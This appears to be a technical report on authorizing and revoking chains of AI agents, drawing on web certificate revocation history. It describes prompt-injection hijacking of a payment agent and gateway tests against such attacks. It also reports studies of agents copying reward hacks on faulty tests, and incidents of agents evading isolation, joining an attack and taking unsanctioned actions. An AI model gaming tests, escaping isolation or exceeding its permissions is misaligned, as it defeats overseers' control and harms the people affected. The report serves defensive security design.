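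To test the gateway separately from the model's own resistance to hijacking, Muruaga assumed the hijacking had already succeeded. After an agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call. The test paired ordinary tasks with attacks in 609 combinations across office work, banking, travel and team chat. Checking actions against the stated purpose cut the success rate of attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attempts to manipulate records from 90.5% to 12.1%.

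Across all attack types, 18 attacks got past the full system. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user. If a task involved writing to the user's records, for example, the gateway could not distinguish a calendar entry the user wanted from one the attacker wanted. C's payment has the same problem, because "pay a supplier of machine parts" describes both the fraudulent payment and the real one.

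The system also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, agents completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points less often when a simulated person could approve those actions. Completion of banking tasks fell the most under the strict setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The protection depends on how well a person or program turns the task into lists of actions before the work starts, and a list that is too narrow stops the agent from finishing.

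### What changes between one agent and the next

Even a carefully written purpose may not reach the agent that needs it. Suppose the firm tells A to use suppliers with a trading history and to ask if in doubt. A asks B to find a reliable supplier, and B tells C to pay the one it has found. Each message is a reasonable summary of the one before, but C never receives the requirement for a trading history or the instruction to ask.

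The service that receives C's request may have even less information. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, consider only one member of a chain of agents, typically the latest caller. Tallam bases this on how the programs work and doesn't measure how often it causes harm. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the same loss of information from experience designing such systems for companies. A valid token doesn't show that a particular call is what the person at the start of the chain asked for.

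Tallam proposes deciding on the whole chain at once by applying the narrowing rule to the unexpired permissions of every agent in it. In tests of the core software, this calculation was correct on every trial and took a few microseconds per decision, but the tests did not involve live agents doing real tasks. The calculation works only on limits that software can compare, so "ask if in doubt" would have to be replaced by a more definite rule, such as requiring approval for any new supplier. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people should decide before the work begins which of an agent's actions need review, because the agent should not decide this during a task.

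Agents can also lose track of where a piece of information came from. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who gave authority to whom and another of where content came from and where it may go. In the parts purchase, the fraudster appears only in the content graph, so a service that checks authority alone will not detect the fraudster.

Provenance labels, which mark each piece of data with its source, would let a service use both graphs. Zhou and Zhang explain that information can be useful in making a decision without being a valid basis for authorising anything. A trusted directory, for instance, can supply a recipient's address but can't authorise sending the recipient more data. The payment service could require account numbers to come from the firm's supplier records. C's request would then fail because its account number came from the open web, even if C had found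 the page convincing.

These labels have to be accurate, which is difficult when a language model handles the data. C's model may read B's message, a supplier's catalogue and the fraudster's page before it writes down an account number, and the output doesn't show which of them the number came from. A cautious system could label everything the model writes as untrusted, but then C could never pay anyone. It would be better for ordinary software to copy the number directly from the supplier records. When B and C belong to different companies, C can't see B's inner workings, so C's operator has to trust B's labels.

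Muruaga tested a related kind of label in a simulation. The software recorded the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data an agent had read, then blocked the agent from sending anything outside. This stopped all but 1.7% of 544 attempts to steal data, but 59.2% of another 510 attacks, which did harm directly, still succeeded. The simulation was simpler than the system it imitated, and its labels recorded how secret the data was, not who had written it, so the result is weak evidence of how well source labels would protect a payment.

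Information about a later change in an agent's condition may also fail to reach the other agents. If B is hijacked after it delegates to C, C still has a valid token and may be working perfectly, but its instructions now come from an attacker. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) addresses this by separating the authority an agent has received, *D*, from the part it may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*). The rule *E*(*t*) ⊆ *D* means that the usable part can shrink but never exceed the original grant. A warning about B would restrict C's work for B without affecting C's other jobs, and a warning about C could trigger a review of what B was doing. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples instead of experiments. The design relies on another system to detect the hijacking, and in the parts purchase that detection might happen only after C had paid.

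### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

An agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and email outsiders can leak the documents by email without exceeding either permission. Narrowing the permissions doesn't solve this when the agent needs both for its work. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how to authorise agents, identify how to limit combined actions as one of the main unresolved gaps.

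Muruaga's gateway uses its session history to deal with combinations. Each agent's scope *S* has four parts: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the combinations of actions *X* that it may not complete. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the limits for the new agent's role:

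*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The first three parts follow the narrowing rule from the previous section. The prohibitions combine by union (∪), so a subagent inherits every prohibition on the agents above it and may get new ones. Suppose the list forbids both reading a confidential document and sending an external message in the same session. After an agent reads such a document, the gateway adds "read" to the history. If any agent in the session then tries to send an external message, the gateway refuses.

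An attacker might avoid the forbidden pair by copying the document into a shared file and sending it through an internal channel. The gateway can also forbid longer sequences, in this case reading, then writing, then sending internally. It detects a sequence even if the agent does other things in between.

Muruaga's proof that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome requires more than handling requests one at a time. The list must also include at least one pair of actions that each such outcome needs. A test on 1,054 prepared attacks shows how much depends on the list:

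| Attacks that succeeded | No controls | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

The complete list for this test had only eight pairs, so writing one may not take much work. But an organisation can't be sure it has thought of every harmful combination, and leaving out one pair undid much of the protection. The remaining 60.4% were single harmful actions within the agent's permissions. C's payment was an action of this kind, so neither the list nor the session history would have stopped it.

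The history also covers only one session. The gateway doesn't stop an agent that reads a document in one session and sends it in another, as Muruaga acknowledges. The proof assumes that attackers can't tamper with the gateway, its signing keys or its log. If a chain spans several companies, each might run its own gateway. When B reads a customer list at one company and C sends the email from another, neither gateway's history includes both actions. The companies could share a history, but each would then reveal some of its activity to the others.

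### Influence without delegation

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without delegating anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to detect the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

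Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record showing the code their teammates had submitted and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. All the agents had the same tools and the same rule against cheating.

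In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The agents seem to have treated a description of how the checking worked as permission to exploit it.

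Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Acceptance therefore explained only part of the cheating. Every honest solution had failed, and the cheat also showed the agents code that would pass.

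To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share ended at 12%. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

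Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this effect. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if they had not. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

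Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to purchasing. But if payment agents share a log showing that one of them skipped a supplier check and the payment went through, others may also skip it. Controls on delegation would not catch this, because no permission passes between the agents.

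Agents have also coordinated or exceeded their tasks outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 10 of 122 evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without escaping the test environment.

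### When a limit on the damage is enough

There is still a strong case for narrow permissions. An agent that can't send external messages can't be talked into leaking a file through one, whatever it reads. Muruaga also proves that if permissions can only narrow at each hop and every subagent inherits the record of what the chain has already used up, a hijacked agent can reach no more than the agent above it could. It may reach just as much if the agent above passed on everything. In the parts purchase, the fraudster could take at most $3,000 through C.

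That may be good enough for the firm. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 leads C to a page with planted text, and the text works 2% of the time. The average loss is then at most $3,000 × 0.001 × 0.02, or six cents per purchase, which is probably much less than the cost of having a person check every supplier. This estimate would be far too low if a fraudster got such a page to the top of the search results for a common part. Even then, the firm could lose no more than $3,000 on one purchase, provided the payment service adds up all payments made under the same grant.

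A cap works well here because the harm is an amount of money that the firm can afford to lose. It works less well when a single permitted action does all the damage, such as publishing a trade secret or deleting the only copy of a file. Even if the agent may send the secret to only one outsider, it could pick the wrong one. The owner could fix the recipient in advance, require a person's approval, or keep the secret away from the agent. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

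A cap that satisfies the firm may not be enough for the company that runs C. If C makes payments for 10,000 customers, each with a $3,000 limit, text that reliably hijacks C could cost the customers up to $30 million in total. The company would need a limit on payments to any one new account across all its customers, which no one customer's token can provide.

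## Expiry and revocation

If the company that runs C discovers the planted page an hour after the $2,800 payment, its customers will want C's permissions to end at once. Expiry ends a permission automatically at a time its issuer set in advance. Revocation ends it earlier, but only at services that have learned of the revocation. Suspension is a revocation that the issuer can lift later.

Cooper and colleagues' certificate standard lets a CA put a certificate on hold and later release it, though the industry's rules forbid this for websites. Suspension may suit agents better, because a warning about an agent is often only a suspicion. In Khan and Syed's design, an agent's usable permission can shrink while the original grant stays in place, so a service could block C during an investigation and restore its access afterwards without a new token.

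### Revocation lists and status checks

Ellison and colleagues compare the early revocation lists to the books of bad checking account numbers that supermarkets once kept at the checkout. The clerk accepted any number that wasn't in the book, and threw the book away when a new edition arrived.

A certificate revocation list (CRL) works in much the same way. The CA signs a file that lists the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time of revocation and the reason. Each certificate contains the address of the list that covers it. The list has an expiry date. A browser can reuse its copy until that date, and the CA must regularly publish a new list even if nothing has changed. A new list can take days to appear, as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) points out. The browser also has to download entries for thousands of certificates to check one.

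The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser ask about a single certificate:

1. The browser finds the address of the CA's status server in the certificate and sends it the serial number.
2. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the period for which the answer holds, typically several days.
3. The browser checks the signature and refuses the connection if the answer is "revoked".

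The user has to wait for the answer, and the CA learns which site the user is visiting. "Stapling" avoids both problems by having the website fetch the signed answer about its own certificate and send it to each visitor with the certificate.

The browser also needs a rule for when a revocation check gets no answer. Most browsers accept the certificate, which is called soft-fail. If they refused it (hard-fail), an outage at one CA could make all its customers' websites unreachable, and users would probably blame the browser.

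Soft-fail gives little protection against an active attacker. Somebody who has stolen a bank's private key must get between the bank and its customers to use it, for example by joining a customer's wireless network. From there, the attacker can usually also block the browser's request to the status server, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the stolen certificate. Stapling alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can leave out the stapled answer. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers that use OCSP still soft-fail.

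### What browsers checked in 2015

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) measured how well this system worked in practice. Liu and colleagues extracted 5,067,476 valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet's public addresses, made between October 2013 and March 2015. From October 2014 they checked the certificates' status daily.

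CAs had revoked more than 8% of the certificates, partly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw found in 2014 that could expose private keys. Almost 1% of the certificates that servers were still using had been revoked. Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for either kind of check, so browsers could not have learned if they were revoked.

The researchers then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with 244 certificate setups. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every desktop browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate if it couldn't obtain its revocation status. Chrome relied on a short list of revocations that Google selected and sent out, which covered only 0.35% of revoked certificates.

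One reason for the neglect was the burden of checking. The median certificate's revocation list was a tolerable 51 KB, but the largest list was 76 MB, and only 3% of the certificates were on servers that supported stapling. Liu and colleagues also describe website administrators who saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers who used the rarity of revocation to justify not checking. The 8% figure suggests that the browser makers had the weaker excuse, at least after Heartbleed.

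### Lists in the browser and shorter lifetimes

Browser makers have since started collecting the CAs' revocation lists, compressing them and sending the result to every browser in advance, when an attacker is less likely to be able to interfere. *Atlas* (2026), a proposal for certificates in household and industrial devices, copies this approach from CRLite, the best-known such system, which Firefox switched on for desktop users in 2025. CRLite uses compact filters that can test whether a certificate is on the list without storing the whole list. The browser checks its own copy, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking a status server and would have to keep the browser from updating for long enough that its copy predates the revocation.

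Let's Encrypt, one of the largest CAs, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. It gave privacy as the main reason, since the service could reveal who was visiting which website.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers set common rules, has also cut how long a website's certificate may last. It adopted the current schedule in April 2025:

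| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Some certificates already expire much sooner than this. Let's Encrypt offers one that lasts about six days, and the Forum's rules don't require CAs to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes.

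Expiry also helps when nobody requests revocation. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) identified 675,000 certificates that were still valid after their domain registrations had ended. Somebody had re-registered about 33,000 of those names. If the new owner is a different person, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for the new owner's website. The previous owner has no reason to report this, and the CA may not know that the name has changed hands. With a shorter lifetime, the certificate expires sooner without either of them doing anything.

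### DigiCert's 83,267 certificates

CAs can be slow to revoke even when they know they must. On 29 July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, reported a mistake in how it checked that customers controlled their domains. In one method, the customer published a random code in the domain's address records. The code should have started with an underscore so that it wouldn't be mistaken for an ordinary website name, but DigiCert's system had left the underscore out. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) explains that the Forum's rules give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that the domain check was unreliable.

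Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report to Mozilla, gives the sequence of events in universal time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the mistake |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It has identified the affected certificates and tells customers it will revoke them within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants the order |
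| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all revocations, for up to 120 hours in total |
| 3 August, evening | It has revoked all 83,267 website certificates |

The customer was Alegeus Technologies, which runs a payment platform for health benefits. It obtained a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant in urgent cases without hearing the other side. According to the CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that a delay would not harm DigiCert, and that the whole problem was DigiCert's fault. Hundreds of Alegeus's clients also had to help replace the certificates, and their contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice.

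DigiCert's standard terms allowed it to revoke without notice. But the court did not have all the contract documents, and the main service agreement had no relevant clause on revocation. The two companies soon settled.

The order protected only Alegeus, yet DigiCert gave everyone more time. It had intended to refuse all extensions, so it had no process for judging requests. Once one customer had an exception, many others asked for one, and staff couldn't separate real emergencies from ordinary inconvenience before the deadline. DigiCert (2024) told customers that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) of disruption to websites and applications. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that even with the extension, a large German telecommunications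 company had to schedule extra Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates.

These harms fell immediately and visibly on DigiCert's paying customers. Prompt revocation would have protected internet users who don't pay DigiCert and would never have known they were protected. The main pressure to revoke promptly came from browser makers, who can stop trusting a CA altogether. Chrome's representatives told DigiCert that they had no authority to waive the rules, but that this delay alone would not lead to punishment.

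A reader commenting on the 2024 article fairly objected that leaving Alegeus's certificates in place for a few days posed little risk, since Alegeus had plainly authorised them, as its lawsuit confirmed. But DigiCert could not quickly tell whether an impostor held any of the rest of the 83,267 certificates. A strict deadline makes needless work for most customers, but without one the CA would have to assess thousands of requests for delay while a possible impostor kept a working certificate.

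Revenue doesn't fully explain such delays. Let's Encrypt charges nothing for certificates, and in 2020 it had to revoke about three million of them because of a software bug. *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* reports that Let's Encrypt revoked 1,706,505 by the deadline and left about a million others unrevoked, many still in use, because it feared breaking the sites that relied on them.

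DigiCert mainly blamed a lack of automation. Most affected customers replaced certificates by hand, and some mistook the warning email for a phishing attempt. Some customers with automated renewal also missed the deadline, because most of them had not adopted ARI, an extension that lets a certificate authority tell a customer's software to renew early.

An agent company could face the same conflict of interest. Cancelling C's permissions for 10,000 customers would interrupt all their work, and most of them would not have lost any money. The firm should therefore be able to cancel its own permission without asking C's operator. This is often difficult on the web. *Managed TLS Under Migration* notes that domain owners generally have no direct control over revocation when a hosting platform obtains certificates for them.

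### Acting on a statement known to be false

Suppose a certificate authority (CA) publishes a revocation list that is valid for a week, and an hour later a customer reports a stolen key. Under the usual practice, the CA can publish a new list straight away, but browsers that have just downloaded the old one may keep using it. Ellison and colleagues criticise this because the outcome depends on which list happens to reach the browser. An attacker who can block delivery of the new list can stop the revocation from taking effect without breaking any cryptography.

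Their own system, SPKI, makes the delay in revocation predictable. Every revocation list has a start and an end date, and the issuer may not release a replacement that takes effect before the current list ends. A relying party without a current list must reject the certificate. The delay can't be shortened in an emergency, so in this example the false certificate remains valid for almost a week.

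Anyone who sets a certificate's validity period is deciding how long to let others "believe and act on a statement you know to be false". Ellison and colleagues would set the period by estimating the expected losses, which is different from asking how long the certificate is likely to stay accurate. A supplier may use the same bank account for ten years, but a firm would not want to keep paying into that account for ten years after learning that a fraudster had taken it over.

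They also record an argument by the cryptographer Ron Rivest that the issuer should not decide this alone. In commerce, the party that accepts a certificate (the relying party) often bears the risk, so it should decide how recent the information must be. A payment service might accept hour-old proof for a catalogue search but insist on a fresh answer before sending $2,800. SPKI supports this with a one-time check, in which the relying party sends a random number with its question and the signed answer must include that number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

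### Six hundred actions after the decision

Delays in revocation matter more with agents because they can act quickly. Suppose agent C holds a five-minute token, performs two actions a second, and services accept the token until it expires. If the firm cancels C's access just after the server issues the token, C can still perform 5 × 60 × 2 = 600 actions.

| Time until the permission ends | Actions at two a second |
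|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 600 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 3 hours | 21,600 |

Fermilab gives its grid jobs tokens that last three hours. These jobs normally run code a physicist wrote, so comparing them with AI agents is not entirely fair to Fermilab.

The harm C could do in 600 actions depends on its other limits. A shared counter would still keep it from spending more than $3,000, but C could send 600 emails or delete 600 records unless someone had limited those too.

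Storing status answers lengthens the delay. Suppose the payment service asks B's company whether C's permission is still valid, B's company asks A's company, and A's company asks the firm. Each stores the answer for five minutes. The firm cancels the permission at 12:00:

| Who stores the answer | Last receives "valid" | Relies on it until |
|---|---|---|
| A's company | Just before 12:00 | 12:05 |
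| B's company | Just before 12:05 | 12:10 |
| The payment service | Just before 12:10 | 12:15 |

Three five-minute caches can therefore add up to fifteen minutes, or 1,800 actions. The total could be higher if the last service in the chain issued tokens. If it gave C a new five-minute token just before 12:15, C could continue until 12:20.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revoking delegations between agents, gives the number of actions an agent could perform after the decision to revoke as *v* × (TTL + *δ*). *v* is the number of actions per second, TTL is the lifetime of the token and *δ* is the time news of the revocation takes to arrive. At two actions per second, with a lifetime of 300 seconds and a delay of 900, C could perform 2 × (300 + 900) = 2,400 actions after the decision.

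The cache times add up only because each company starts a new expiry period when it receives the answer. If the firm's answer carried an expiry time of 12:05, and everyone who passed it on had to keep that time, all three copies would expire together. SPKI does this by intersecting the validity dates of every certificate and status answer, so a chain expires as soon as any one of them does. An agent standard could adopt the same rule with almost no extra work.

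### The price of short lifetimes

An attacker can defeat a soft-fail revocation check by blocking a message, but can't get around a short token lifetime that way, because a hijacked agent needs a new token once its old one expires. Short lifetimes also improve the issuer's incentives. DigiCert had to act against its customers to end their certificates, whereas an issuer of five-minute tokens only has to stop renewing them.

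The main drawback is dependence on the issuer. If the server that renews C's token fails, C and every other agent that relies on that server stop within five minutes. A website with a 47-day certificate can renew it two weeks early and survive an outage of several days. Fermilab's staff rejected lifetimes shorter than three hours because of this dependence. Hard-fail status checks carry the same risk, and *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) notes that even a small status server covering few certificates has to be highly available.

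Shorter token lifetimes also mean more renewals. A million agents with three-hour tokens need about 93 renewals a second, while five-minute tokens would raise this to 3,333. A large provider could easily handle that rate, but a small one might not, so short lifetimes could push companies towards a few central services. Their operators would see when every agent was active, much as OCSP server operators could see which websites people visited.

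Clock errors also matter more when tokens are short-lived. If the payment service's clock is two minutes ahead, it will accept a five-minute token for only three minutes. Some jobs also run longer than any sensible token lifetime. South notes that long-running tasks need a secure way to renew access, and the credential that permits renewal then becomes the target for theft or misuse. Short tokens protect the firm only if somebody reconsiders the permission at each renewal. If a program renews C's token automatically for a month without checking anything, C effectively has a one-month token.

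No single lifetime suits every action. C could use an hour-long token to search catalogues, a five-minute token to request quotes, and a one-time check before paying. An outage would then stop payments at once but leave searching unaffected.

### Cancelling one delegation among several

So far the firm has cancelled C's permission directly. Usually it would cancel something further up the chain, and the cancellation would have to reach C. This is fairly easy if one authorization server issued every token, because the server can keep a record of which tokens came from which.

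When agents narrow their tokens offline, no server has such a record. The payment service can still reject every token that descends from the firm's original grant, since they all carry its serial number, but that stops A too. To cancel only B's branch, A needs an identifier for that branch and a way to get it to every service where B or its subagents might appear. A may not know that C exists. The token could include the address of a list where A's company publishes the delegations it has cancelled. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* proposes something similar for websites that let a delivery network act for them. Each domain owner would publish its own list, which would stay short because it covers only that owner's delegations.

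The harder problem is what to cancel. Suppose the firm has a second agent, F, which pays utility bills and also uses C. C then has two sources of authority, one through A and B and the other through F:

- The firm → A → B → C
- The firm → F → C

A then finds a cheaper specialist and withdraws its delegation to B. B should lose its authority, but C should still be able to pay the firm's utility bills. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would also stop C from paying them, which is called over-revocation.

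The opposite error can occur if F doesn't exist. C should then lose its authority when B does. But if C belongs to a different company, and the system cancels only agents in its own company's records, C keeps working.

VERA avoids both errors by asking which agents can still trace their authority to a source that services trust. Let *G* be the graph of all delegations, *e* the withdrawn one, and reach(*G*) the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted source by following delegations. The agents to cancel are:

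*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The backslash means "except those in". In the example, reach(*G*) is {A, B, C, F}. Without the delegation from A to B, the set is {A, C, F}, so VERA cancels only B. The calculation applies to each permission separately, so C keeps the permission it received from F but loses the one it received from B.

The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If B and F both withdraw from C, software that calculates each withdrawal separately against the original graph would leave C active with no source of authority, because each calculation would still count the other path. Liu, Yu and Jiang sampled 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and calculating each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets.

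The study also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The study then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result in only 35.7% of cases, and cancelling within one company did so in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but its own rule defined what counted as right. The workflows were designed for the study, so the percentages don't show how often these errors would occur in commercial use.

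A relying party can check VERA's result without contacting a central server. It receives a signed path for each surviving agent and, for each cancelled agent, a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted. The agent's company signs this list so that nobody can make a live agent look cancelled by hiding one of those delegations. Checking the evidence took about 0.23 seconds for a graph of 1,000 agents, and is needed once per revocation, not once per request. But the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so the payment service would learn a good deal about who hires whom. Companies that treat their suppliers as confidential may refuse to provide this evidence.

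VERA assumes that one valid source of authority is enough. If the firm required both A and its finance department to approve C, a different rule would be needed to stop C when either approval is lost.

The effect of a cancellation should also depend on the reason for it. If A drops B over B's prices, C can keep working for F. If A drops B because C has just paid a fraudster, C should lose all its authority, including what F gave it. The same distinction applies to certificates. Two CAs can certify the same intermediate key, so browsers may still find a valid path through one CA after the other has revoked its certificate. That is useful if the CA that revoked is closing down, but if somebody has stolen the intermediate's key, both CAs must revoke. A cancellation message between agent companies therefore needs to state whether it ends a relationship or reports a compromised agent.

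### Getting the news to every service

Services can send each other such messages as events happen instead of waiting for the next status check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages that report, for example, that a user's session has ended or that a credential has changed. If C's operator told the payment service about the hijacking at once, the 600 actions might be reduced to a handful.

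To restrict only the jobs that depend on C, as Khan and Syed propose, the service also needs a trustworthy record of which agent delegated to which.

Event messages have the same weakness as soft-fail. If an attacker blocks the message, or a server drops it, the payment service goes on accepting C. Khan and Syed's solution is to refuse a request when required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date. The sender therefore has to confirm regularly that nothing has changed, and an outage of the message service stops work. A less strict arrangement would combine messages with short-lived tokens. The messages would usually end C's access within seconds, and if they failed to arrive, the token's expiry would end it within five minutes.

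### What cancellation cannot undo

By the time anyone learns about C's fraudulent payment, these measures can't recover the money. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of revocation depends on how far an action has progressed. Revoking access to a database prevents future reads, but the agent may still have copies of what it has already read. Cancelling C's token doesn't stop a payment C has already submitted, because the payment service is now carrying it out. Revocation also can't recall information that has reached an outsider.

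Sometimes nobody knows how far an action got, for instance when the connection fails just after C sends the $2,800 payment. Revoking C's permission prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Until the service confirms whether it did, the firm should keep the money set aside, or another agent could spend it and take the total over the budget.

Payment numbers catch a duplicate only if the agent sends the same request again. After a failure, an agent might instead split the payment in two or switch to another payment service, and the service receiving the new request would not recognise it as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang observe that some services can cancel a pending request or report its outcome, while others can do neither.

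The firm could therefore choose services partly by how long they allow an action to be reversed. If the payment service held every first payment to a new account for 24 hours, the operator who discovered the planted page after an hour could still stop the $2,800 payment. The hold would delay payments to honest suppliers by a day, but only the first payment to each. A leaked document can't be recalled after it is sent, so the delay has to come before the agent sends it.

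## Compromise of a trusted issuer and the power to exclude it

Revocation works only if the issuer knows which certificates or tokens are bad. If an attacker takes over a certificate authority (CA), or the CA delegates its issuing power to a company that misuses it, there may be no complete list of the bad certificates. The alternative is to stop trusting the issuer altogether. On the web, that decision belongs to the companies that maintain root stores, mainly browser makers.

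### Any CA could vouch for any site

Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful CA available, a careless CA can issue another one for the bank's domain. Browsers accept either certificate, so an attacker only has to find the weakest CA. This is possible because a CA without a name constraint can sign for any name, and hardly any CAs had such a constraint.

Suppose each of the 683 organisations that held trusted CA certificates in March 2013 had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.999^683, or about 50%.

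Since 2017, CAs have had to obey a record in which a domain's owner lists the CAs that may issue certificates for it. Serrano, Hadan and Camp note in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)* that this doesn't prevent false certificates. The CA, not the browser, checks the record, so an attacker who controls the CA can skip the check.

Services that accept agents' tokens could avoid this problem by letting each customer name the authorization server that may issue tokens for its account, and rejecting tokens from any other. In the parts purchase, a break-in at another company's server would then not endanger the firm's money. But if the payment service accepted tokens for any account from any server on a shared approved list, it would have the same weakness as the web, where a break-in at one trusted issuer can endanger everyone.

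### Comodo's outside partner

Comodo, one of the largest CAs, let outside partners called registration authorities check applicants and order certificates. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into one partner's account, created a new user and ordered nine certificates. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists the targets, which included login pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft. The attacker received at least one of the certificates. Comodo's own keys were safe, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates as soon as it found them.

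Browser makers had assessed Comodo, but Comodo relied on its partners for the most important check, whether an applicant controlled the domain. Comodo had already had a warning in 2008, when a researcher obtained a certificate for mozilla.com through Certstar, a Comodo reseller that did not check domain control, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*.

According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), the response was difficult because Comodo had issued the nine certificates directly from a root, without an intermediate CA that browsers could block. The same root had directly issued about 85,000 public certificates, so distrusting it would have broken many legitimate sites. Mozilla instead wrote the serial numbers of the fraudulent certificates into Firefox and asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate for each partner. Mozilla also kept the attack secret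 until the update was ready on 22 March because it feared that attackers would block the update. It later called this the wrong decision, because users could have protected themselves sooner.

An agent company that works through resellers could follow Mozilla's advice and give each reseller its own signing key. Services could then reject one reseller's agents and keep accepting the others.

### DigiNotar loses track of its certificates

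DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, gives the early findings of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Earliest traces of the attackers |
| 10 July | They create a false certificate for Google's domains |
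| 19 July | DigiNotar finds 128 false certificates and revokes them |
| 20 July | It finds another 129 |
| 27 July | It revokes 75 more |
| 4 August | Use of the false Google certificate rises sharply |
| 27 August | A user in Iran reports a warning from Chrome |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. The attackers had reached every CA server with a single username and a weak password, because all the servers belonged to one Windows domain. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection.

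DigiNotar's system had no record of the Google certificate, so the status check also failed to flag it. Following the standard of the time, DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise. On 1 September the company changed that response to "revoked".

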